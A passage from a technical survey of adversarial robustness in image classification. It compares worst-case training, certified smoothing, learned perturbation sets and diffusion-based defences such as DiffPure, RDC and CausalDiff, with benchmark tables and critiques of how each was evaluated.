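The objective doesn't include the probability of each change, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. In the one-word spam filter from earlier, 40% of mail is spam, and the word appears in 10% of spam and 60% of other mail. If $S(x)$ allows anyone to add the word, the filter with the best worst-case accuracy blocks nothing and classifies 60% of mail correctly. Blocking messages without the word would have a worst-case accuracy of only 36%, because all the spam would get through and 40% of other mail would be blocked.

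Suppose spammers actually add the word to only a tenth of the spam that lacks it. A filter with a correct model of the attacker would then block messages without the word and be right 68% of the time. If the spammers later add the word to all their spam, that filter's accuracy falls to 36% until someone updates it, while the worst-case filter's stays at 60%. Worst-case training gives up some accuracy to avoid relying on an estimate of the adversary's habits, though it still requires knowing what the adversary is able to do.

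### Certified smoothing

A network that resists PGD may still fail against a better attack. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the predicted label. One of the best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

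Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is more than half. Then no change with an $L_2$ size below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.64. With 99% of the votes, it is 1.16. In practice the program estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

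Smoothing turns accuracy under random noise into protection against only small deliberate changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.74, which is larger than either of those radii. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often take much longer to classify an input, or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks.

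### Current results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers compare adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more care. This rule would exclude ABS, which searches for latent values, and deep CAMA, which uses random draws.

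Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The best results were:

| | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
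| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four records belong to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network's features after training. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so these were still the records in 2025 and 2026. A much larger unlisted network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

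On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, $L_\infty$ attacks still make the most robust model on record misclassify about a fifth of the images that it would otherwise classify correctly. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

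More computing power alone is unlikely to make classifiers as robust as humans. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to work out how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. It predicts that current approaches would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

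### Training with a diffusion model

Adversarial training tends to overfit. Accuracy on attacked test images can fall partway through training while the training loss keeps improving. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective remedy so far is to add millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step.

In February 2026 they proposed using the model's internal features as well. During training, the diffusion model receives the original image with some noise added, and the classifier receives the attacked version. An extra term in the loss rewards the classifier for computing similar features:

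$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\left(h_{\text{classifier}}(x'),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}(x+\text{noise})\right)$$

A small network maps the classifier's feature vector into the diffusion model's space, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the mapped vector and the diffusion model's feature vector. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.2. The operator needs the diffusion model only for training, so classification takes no longer than before.

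On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the extra term raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 50 million synthetic images and a different network, it raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. Synthetic data therefore seems to contribute far more than the features do. On ImageNet, the features raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%. These networks are smaller than the record holders and did not beat them.

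Huang and colleagues also tried features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images instead of generating them. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached with no extra features. The benefit therefore depends on something about learning to generate images, not on exposure to noise alone, even though the final classifier is discriminative.

### Attacks outside the trained set

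The min-max objective controls the loss only inside $S(x)$, so a network can satisfy it perfectly and still misclassify an image just outside $S(x)$. For example, an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 0.5. This is about 16 times the usual $L_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10, so training under the $L_\infty$ limit never includes such a change.

Huang and colleagues tested their $L_\infty$-trained networks against $L_2$ attacks of this size. The best one reached 73.7% accuracy, slightly below the 76.4% average of the 20 models on RobustBench's $L_2$ list and well below the list's record of 87.3%. On ImageNet, an $L_2$ attack with a budget of 2 reduced one network's accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 56.4% under the $L_\infty$ attack it was trained on. That $L_\infty$ attack could change an image by an $L_2$ distance of up to 6.1, so the network was less accurate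 against a much smaller change of a kind it had not been trained on.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing framework and runs attacks in three norms on ten models from the CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$ leaderboard, to look for failures that tests in a single norm would miss.

### Random corruption and ImageNet-C

A designer who is worried about accidents can replace the maximum with an average:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x'|x)}\left[\ell(x',y;w)\right]$$

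The distribution $p(x'|x)$ describes how an input $x$ might be accidentally corrupted into $x'$, and the model is trained on corrupted images drawn from it. Common corruptions therefore count for more than rare ones, which is sensible when nobody chooses them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, and it became the standard test of this kind of robustness. It consists of ImageNet test images altered by 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog, snow and changes in contrast, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark was meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruption in general, so a designer who trains on the same 15 corruptions learns little from the score.

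RobustBench ranks models on its ImageNet corruption leaderboard by their ImageNet-C results. Its maintainers later added a second test with more realistic corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC, because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, according to their notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. In May 2022 the maintainers found that they had been resizing and cropping the test images unnecessarily. Correcting this swapped the top two models, so small differences in the ranking are not very reliable.

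A classifier that handles random corruptions well may still fail against an adversary. Suppose a classifier is correct on 99.9% of random corruptions. An adversary who knows which corruption causes an error can make it fail every time. Even an adversary who can only try corruptions at random and observe the results will find one that works after about 1,000 attempts on average.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

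Both approaches need a description of the possible changes. A distance limit is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for everything that fog or evening light can do to a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set of possible changes from pairs of images, each with an original $x$ and an altered version $x'$.

Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder. It describes each change with a short list of numbers, the code $u$, and its decoder $g(u,x)$ applies that change to the original. Training maximises the ELBO for the altered image given the original:

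$$\log p(x'|x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(u|x,x')}\left[\log p(x'|u,x)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(u|x,x')\,\|\,p(u|x)\right)$$

The encoder $q$ takes both images as input and infers the code. The first term encourages accurate reconstruction of the altered image. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to those the model predicts from the original alone, which matters because the altered image will not be available when the model generates new changes.

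The expected codes have mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which another network computes. The learned set contains everything the decoder can produce from codes within a radius $\epsilon$ of the mean, measured in standard deviations:

$$S(x) = \left\{\, g(u,x) \;:\; \left\|\frac{u-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\|_2 \leq \epsilon \,\right\}$$

This set can replace the distance limit in the min-max objective, with PGD searching over codes instead of pixels. Smoothing also works if the program adds noise to the codes. The smoothing guarantee then covers changes the decoder can produce, which may not include every real change.

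Wong and Kolter want a learned set to contain a close copy of each real altered image, so that worst-case training does not miss it, and they want random samples from the set to resemble real changes. They prove that good values of both terms in the training objective imply both properties. But the radius at which the proof guarantees a close copy grows with the KL term. At the average KL value they measured on CIFAR-10, 69.3, that radius exceeds 11.8, but the largest set in their robustness tests had a radius of 10.2. The small reconstruction errors they measured are therefore better evidence than the proof that the sets they used contain close copies.

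For CIFAR-10, they learned a set from 12 common corruptions at the highest severity. They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on clean images, the same corruptions, three new ones, and the worst corruption PGD could find within the learned set at two radii.

| Training | Clean | Same corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
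| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst case in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| On the worst case under an $L_\infty$ limit | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

The second row shows that average performance can be a poor guide to performance under attack. Training on corrupted images gave 87.7% accuracy on random corruptions, but only 17.8% when an adversary could choose from the larger set. For random corruptions, training on random samples from the learned set worked as well as worst-case training. The worst-case search helped only when the test included an adversary.

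That adversary searched the same learned set that the best classifier had trained on, so the test does not cover corruptions that the decoder cannot produce. The attacker behaved as the defender assumed, as in the spam experiments of 2004.

Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. They used it to train networks that label the materials in an image. Compared with training directly on the photographs, worst-case training raised accuracy under the most damaging lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under the real lighting conditions from 45.2% to 41.7%.

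Photographing the same scene twice can provide both an original image and a changed version, but the operator of a spam filter rarely sees both the original message and its disguised version. A model trained on paired photographs learns $p(x'|x)$ for changes that nobody chose in order to cause an error. It could give the attacker model in Bayes' rule a range of possible changes, but not the adversary's reasons for choosing among them.

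### Learning natural variation without pairs

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, remove the need for pairs. They start with two collections of unlabelled images, such as road signs in sunshine and road signs in snow, which need not show the same signs. They then train a network $G(x,u)$ to turn sunny images into snowy ones, where the code $u$ controls details such as how heavy the snow is. Let $P_A$ be the distribution of sunny images and $P_B$ that of snowy ones. The objective is

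$$\min_G \; d\left(P_B,\;P_{G(x,u)}\right), \qquad x \sim P_A$$

where $u$ comes from a simple random distribution and $d$ measures the distance between the real snowy images and the generated ones. In practice, they use an existing image-translation network called MUNIT, which encodes the content of an image separately from conditions such as weather. The classifier then trains on the same min-max objective as before, with the maximum taken over $u$:

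$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{u} \ell\left(G(x,u),y;w\right)\right]$$

Robey and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the codes. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several at random and keeps the most damaging one. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses gradients to search for the most damaging code. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws several at random and trains on all of them, without looking for the worst case.

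Because the sunny and snowy images are not paired, the network can learn to change a sign's class along with the weather, which makes its label wrong. If half of the signs in each collection are stop signs and half are yield signs, a network that swaps the two classes while adding snow matches the snowy collection as well as a correct network does. A classifier trained on its output would then learn the wrong labels. MUNIT separates content from conditions, which makes this less likely, but matching the two distributions does not rule it out.

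In one experiment, Robey and colleagues learned models of moderate weather and colour changes from a collection of road sign images, then tested classifiers on severe changes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at the highest severity.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with a distance limit | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
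| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT did best in every row, even though the other two methods also had labelled images of the moderate changes and MRT did not. Adversarial training with a distance limit did worse than ordinary training on rain and loss of colour, which move many pixels much further than the limit allows.

A learned change can also be reused on new classes. On ImageNet-C, Robey and colleagues learned each corruption from ten classes of image and applied it to 50 others. Their method, MDA, raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened images and from 8.7% to 24.6% on foggy ones. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of standard image edits, did better in fog, at 29.1%, but scored between 0.6% and 1.1% on three other corruptions. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs, and MDA's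 large advantage on those three corruptions is little evidence that it is the better method.

The worst-case search was not consistently better than random variety. On brightened house numbers, MAT reached 52.2% and MDA 69.5%, while on brightened road signs MAT reached 64.8% and MDA 48.3%. The test images came from fixed collections and no adversary chose the conditions, so the results are evidence about weather and lighting more than about attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes the work as a chapter in its part on distribution shifts.

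### Four approaches compared

Learned sets allow worst-case training and corruption modelling where nobody can write a formula for the change, but the designer still needs examples of the change beforehand. ACRA instead requires the designer to judge the adversary's aims, and deep CAMA lets the designer wait until altered inputs arrive.

| | Assumption about the change | Data needed | Cost at test time | Typical failure |
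|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-aware Bayes, such as ACRA | An adversary picks it to serve his aims, which the designer knows roughly | Clean labelled data, plus estimates of the adversary's options, costs and beliefs | High, because the program weighs many possible originals for each input | The adversary has options that the model omits, or stops attacking |
| A manipulation variable, such as deep CAMA | A hidden cause produces it, independently of the class | Clean labelled data, plus a batch of altered inputs, which can be unlabelled | Moderate, with a separate score for each class and fine-tuning for new manipulations | The manipulation depends on the class, or the model misreads the inputs it fine-tunes on |
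| Worst-case training | It can be anything in a fixed set, however unlikely | Labelled data, plus a distance limit or examples from which to learn the set | One pass, or many noisy copies with smoothing | The change lies outside the set, and accuracy on clean inputs is often lower |
| Corruption modelling | It happens at random, whatever the class or the classifier | Labelled data, plus simulated or real corruptions | One pass | An adversary picks a rare change that causes an error |

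## Diffusion models for classifying and cleaning attacked images, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the autoencoders behind ABS and deep CAMA, diffusion models can model photographs well enough to classify them accurately. From 2022, researchers used diffusion models to defend against attacks, either by cleaning an image before an ordinary network classifies it or by classifying the image directly.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and computes

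$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. Call its prediction $\hat n(x_t,t)$. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often over 1,000 steps. A class-conditional model also receives a label, and its prediction is $\hat n(x_t,t,y)$.

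### Purification

The best-known cleaning method is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds noise to the observed input $x'$, runs the denoising steps to recover a clean image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the denoiser should then replace both with realistic detail. The amount of noise must be moderate, because it has to cover the perturbation without erasing the object.

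In terms of the general formula, purification samples one plausible original from an approximation to $p(x|x')$. It models the attacker's changes as Gaussian noise, and so treats manipulation as corruption. It also discards any information $x'$ provides about the class beyond what the original provides, as averaging over sampled originals does.

Purification is convenient because nobody has to retrain the classifier or predict the attack. *ADBM* (2024), which describes a later purification method, suggests cleaning the images that a large vision-language model receives, without retraining that model. The DiffPure paper acknowledges that its method was too slow for real-time use, and that it could not defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

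*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack as 70.64%, about as good as adversarial training at the time. That figure depended on how well the attack could compute gradients through many denoising steps. Computing them directly needs an impractical amount of memory, so the DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving an equation backwards with a numerical solver. Other teams used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function to compute the gradient.

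Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that both shortcuts had made the defences look more robust than they were. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and the shorter chain fits in memory. They took gradients through this chain and averaged them over 20 random draws, because the defence behaves differently each time it runs. PGD left DiffPure at 74.4% accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the new gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, left it at 63.6%, so it was also too weak for a randomised defence.

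The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. DISCO is a purification method that does not use diffusion.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Purification held up better under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, where the stronger attack lowered DiffPure only from 81.7% to 79.5%.

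Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reached a similar result with exact gradients, which lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 44.5%. They found that part of the perturbation survived the cleaning and fooled the ordinary classifier behind it, even though the attacks did not make the diffusion model output an image of a different class. They therefore used the diffusion model itself as the classifier.

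### Classification by denoising error

A noisy photograph of a cat should be easier to denoise for a network that has the label "cat" than for one that has the label "dog". This intuition has an exact basis, because the denoising error gives an evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(x'|y) \;\geq\; -E_y(x') + C, \qquad E_y(x') = \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\left[w_t\,\|\hat n(x'_t,t,y)-n\|_2^2\right]$$

The latent variables are the noisy versions of the image. A fixed process of adding noise replaces the autoencoder's inference network, so there is no trained encoder for an attacker to fool. The bound compares two Gaussian distributions at each denoising step, so it reduces to a weighted squared error. The weights $w_t$ depend on the noise level, and $C$ is small enough to ignore.

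If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y|x') \approx \frac{\exp(-E_y(x'))}{\sum_{k}\exp(-E_k(x'))}$$

If the only classes are cat and dog, with errors of 2 and 3, the probability of cat is 73%. If the classes are not equally common, the program adds $\log p(y)$ to each score. As with autoencoders, the gap between the bound and the true log-probability may differ between classes and change the answer.

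The classifier has to run the network once for each class at each noise level. With ten classes and 1,000 levels, one prediction takes 10,000 runs, while an ordinary classifier takes one. Chen and colleagues cut this to 1,000 by changing the last layer to predict the noise for every class at once, which required training a new diffusion model. Skipping noise levels hardly affected accuracy on clean images but made the classifier much less robust.

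This plain diffusion classifier labelled 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than earlier autoencoder-based classifiers, but only 35.9% under an $L_\infty$ attack of size 8/255.

Chen and colleagues blamed imperfect training. They worked out that an ideal diffusion model for a given set of images would compare the input with the images of each class, giving most weight to the nearest. In their test, this ideal classifier classified 100% of attacked images correctly. But the ideal model also fits the test images, with their true labels, and an attacked test image is still very close to its original. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that have to classify images they have never seen. Fetaya and colleagues had already shown that a model can be close to the true distribution and still fail.

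### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

To make up for the imperfect model, Chen and colleagues clean the image before classifying it. This cleaning, which they call likelihood maximisation, changes each colour value by up to 8/255 to reduce the denoising error computed without a label. It takes five steps, each at one random noise level. The diffusion classifier then labels the cleaned image. The researchers call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) and tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The spatial attack in the last column moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

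| | Clean images | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) with diffusion data | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

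RDC did better under the $L_\infty$ attack than any other defence in the study, without training on that attack. Under the $L_2$ attack it came second to a network adversarially trained on $L_2$ attacks, which reached 84.8%. Chen and colleagues also report that RDC's average over all three attacks is more than 30 points above the earlier methods, but most of that lead comes from the spatial attack, which did not change the accuracy of the plain diffusion classifier and made RDC misclassify about two more images out of 512. The classifiers may be immune to spatial shifts, or the attack may have failed to find shifts that fool them. Without the spatial attack, RDC's average is about 8.5 points above that of the adversarially trained network.

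The 75.7% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Chen and colleagues obtained it with BPDA, which computes gradients as if cleaning left the image unchanged. Exact gradients needed too much memory for five cleaning steps, so they tested them only on a one-step version. That version scored 69.5% under exact gradients, slightly below the adversarially trained network in the table. It scored 69.9% under BPDA, but this close agreement may not hold for five steps, and BPDA had greatly overstated the robustness of other cleaning methods.

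They did try another attack, which searched for images that fool the classifier and already have a low denoising error, so that the cleaning step would leave them mostly unchanged. It was less effective than BPDA. They also found that DiffPure's gradients varied more than 640 times as much between runs as RDC's, which makes it less likely that randomness alone explains the result. Even so, they write that using one random noise level per cleaning step greatly improved robustness by adding randomness.

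Diffusion classifiers are slow. *ADBM* reports that one RDC prediction takes several hundred times as much computation as the purification method it proposes. Huang and colleagues note that the computation diffusion classifiers need generally grows with the number of classes, which makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical.

### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

Much the same team examined whether a stronger attack might one day break diffusion classifiers too. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof of robustness that covers every attack up to a certain size.

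The score for each class is an average over Gaussian noise. A small change to the image moves this average only a little, however erratic the network is. Suppose that no class probability can change by more than $L$ for each unit of $L_2$ distance. An attacker who moves the image by $r$ can lower the leading class by at most $Lr$ and raise the runner-up by at most $Lr$, so the label is safe as long as

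$$r < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2L}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, this radius could not exceed 0.39 even if the classifier was completely certain, and it averaged only 0.156. The bound is so small because it assumes that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate all the way.

They obtained larger radii from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy copies, but diffusion models train on noisy images. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound for an image that already contains noise at level $\tau$, using only the higher noise levels. In their better version, the score for class $y$ is

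$$-\sum_{t>\tau} w_t\,\|h(x'_\tau,\tau)-h(x'_t,t,y)\|_2^2$$

where $h$ is the network's estimate of the noise-free image. The program denoises the copy once without a label. It then adds more noise, denoises with each label in turn, and checks which label best reproduces the first estimate.

The table gives the share of 512 test images whose label was correct and provably safe within each $L_2$ radius. The ImageNet images were 64 by 64 pixels.

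| Radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

At the three smaller radii, the CIFAR-10 results were 4 to 6 points above those of DensePure, a certified purification method that used extra training data. Using the diffusion model to classify noisy images directly also helped. A simpler combination, which purified each noisy copy and then applied the ordinary diffusion classifier, reached only 68.8% at radius 0.25.

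These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to RDC with its cleaning step, so they do not confirm the 75.7%. They also hold only for $L_2$ distances well below 1.74, which an $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can reach.

The program classified 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, with ten classes and up to 1,000 noise levels. This takes too many network runs for everyday use. Chen and colleagues put the total at a billion, although multiplying those three numbers gives 100 million.

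They reduced the computation by using the same noisy image for every class. Denoising errors vary a lot from one draw of noise to the next, but the difference between two classes on the same draw varies much less. Suppose one draw gives errors of 105 for cat and 107 for dog, and another gives 95 and 97. Cat has the lower error on both draws, but a program that uses the first draw for cat and the second for dog would compare 105 with 97 and choose dog. Sharing the noisy image let them cut the number of noise levels to as few as eight without losing accuracy. For ImageNet, they also eliminated unlikely classes early.

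### CausalDiff

Diffusion classifiers treat the whole image as evidence about the class, including the fur colour and the background. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, instead split the image's causes into two latent variables. (They are a separate group from the deep CAMA team.) The variable $s$ holds the features that determine the class, such as the shape of a horse's ears and nose, and $z$ holds everything else. The model is

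$$p(s)\,p(z)\,p(y|s)\,p(x|s,z)$$

A diffusion model models $p(x|s,z)$, using $z$ to rescale the image features in its network and $s$ to shift them. The label depends on $s$ alone, so once the program has recovered $s$, a small discriminative classifier predicts the label from it.

Training starts from the mutual information between the latent variables and the data, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. The aim is for $s$ and $z$ together to explain the image, for $s$ to explain the label, and for $s$ and $z$ to share as little information as possible. The loss has four terms:

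$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat n(x_t,t,s,z)-n\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(s,y) + \eta\,I(s;z) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(s,z|x)\,\|\,p(s,z)\right)$$

The first is the denoising error when the network receives $s$ and $z$, which is small only if they describe the image well. The second is the usual classification loss for predicting the label from $s$.

The third term penalises information that $s$ and $z$ share. The program cannot compute mutual information exactly, so it uses an estimated upper bound. A small network learns to predict $s$ from $z$, and the penalty grows if the network predicts better on pairs from the same image than on mismatched pairs. In the model, $s$ and $z$ are independent, so this term would be zero. It matters in training because an encoder computes both from the same image, so its outputs can share information.

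The fourth term keeps the encoder's output close to a simple prior distribution, which limits how much detail $s$ and $z$ can carry. The weights are $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = \lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.00001$. Larger values of $\eta$ made the diffusion model collapse. Training uses only the first term for 1,440 passes through the data, then all four terms for another 560.

### Recovering the class features from an attacked image

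CausalDiff classifies an image in three steps. First, it cleans the image with five steps of likelihood maximisation, like RDC, but uses only the 50 lowest of the diffusion model's noise levels, because high noise hides the perturbation as well as the image. Call the result $x^*$. Second, it searches for the latent values that best explain the cleaned image:

$$(s^*,z^*) = \arg\max_{s,z}\,\log p(x^*|s,z)$$

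The search starts from the encoder's estimate and takes ten steps. Third, the small classifier predicts the label from $s^*$ and ignores $z^*$.

The search is essential to the classifier's robustness. When Zhang and colleagues took $s$ straight from the encoder, without cleaning, the classifier labelled 92.0% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. With the search but still no cleaning, it labelled 69.1% correctly under the $L_\infty$ attack. ABS had replaced its encoder with a search for the same reason in 2018, which raised the same doubt about whether the search merely hides gradients from the attacker.

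CausalDiff has no variable for the manipulation. It trains on clean images and relies on the cleaning step to remove the perturbation and on $z$ to absorb what remains. But the training loss does not teach the model to encode a crafted perturbation in $z$, which describes only natural variation, such as colour and background, during training. The attacker also chooses the perturbation that changes $s$ the most. In Deep CAMA, by contrast, $z$ stood for the causes that an adversary could not change. *CausalDiff* also uses an earlier theoretical result to argue that data can determine $s$ and $z$ under mild conditions, which the section on telling content and manipulation apart discusses.

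### The toy study

Before testing the idea on photographs, Zhang and colleagues tried it on 2,000 artificial data points. Each was generated from eight random numbers for $s$ and eight for $z$. A weighted sum of $s$ determined the label, and a random matrix mixed all sixteen numbers into the observed input. They compared four models under PGD attacks with increasing $L_\infty$ budgets.

The discriminative model was the most accurate on clean data but fell to 0% at an attack budget of 1.2. A generative classifier lost little accuracy under attack but was the least accurate on clean data. A causal model with a single latent variable for both class and other features still had 61.4% accuracy at a budget of 6.4. The version that separated $s$ from $z$ had 71.8% but was slightly less accurate on clean data.

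The comparison supports separating the two, but the accuracies are suspiciously high. If the entries of the mixing matrix are around 1, changing each coordinate by about 4 is usually enough to turn a typical point of one class into an equally typical point of the other. The correct label changes too, so an accurate classifier should not keep the old one. An effective attack with a budget of 6.4 should therefore bring accuracy far below 70%, just as an attacker with a large enough budget on MNIST can turn every digit grey. PGD probably failed to find these points in both causal models.

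### CausalDiff on photographs and road signs

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, CausalDiff outperformed every defence Zhang and colleagues compared it with, including RDC. The table shows what each part of CausalDiff contributes, with deep CAMA for comparison.

| | Clean images | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | Spatial | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 90.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 86.39% |
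| Without cleaning | 91.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 91.2% | 81.77% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary classifier | 83.2% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 82.2% | 77.48% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.2% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 27.5% | 12.15% |

The penalty on shared information contributed less than the search. In the version with no cleaning, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack from 69.1% to 65.0%, a difference of about 21 images.

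CausalDiff classified 56.25% of attacked CIFAR-100 images correctly and RDC 53.12%, but CausalDiff was much less accurate on clean images, at 65.6% compared with RDC's 80.5%. The CausalDiff abstract calls 56.25% an average, but it comes from a single $L_\infty$ attack. For German road signs, the abstract gives an average of 82.62% and the introduction 81.79%. The results table supports 82.62%, which is the average over two attacks and artificial fog.

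The attacker in these tests knew the whole defence, and gradients passed through all three steps, so the tests were stricter than the BPDA attack on RDC. But the main attack was AutoAttack, although Lee and Kim had recommended PGD with averaged gradients for randomised defences the year before. The comparison figures suggest that the choice of attack matters. *CausalDiff* reports that DiffPure scores 53.1% under AutoAttack and 81.4% under BPDA, but the best attacks of 2023 had already brought DiffPure below 47%. CausalDiff itself scored 88.5% under BPDA, higher than under AutoAttack, so the BPDA test adds little evidence of its robustness.

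CausalDiff's reported accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack is 83%, nearly 8 points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. No independent team seems to have published an adaptive re-test of CausalDiff, and until one does, this figure is best read as an upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted $s$ and $z$ for 5,000 test images. The values of $s$ formed a separate cluster for most classes, with some overlap between dogs, cats and birds, while $z$ showed no relation to the class. Some clustering of $s$ was inevitable, because the label comes from $s$ and they plotted only images that the model had classified correctly. Classifying one image took about five seconds on a graphics processor, compared with a hundredth of a second for an ordinary network.

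### Frozen diffusion features

Using the diffusion model only to extract features takes much less computation. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image, pass it once through a diffusion model trained without labels, and take the activations of one internal block as features. They build a discriminative classifier by training a small classifier on these features, leaving the diffusion model unchanged.

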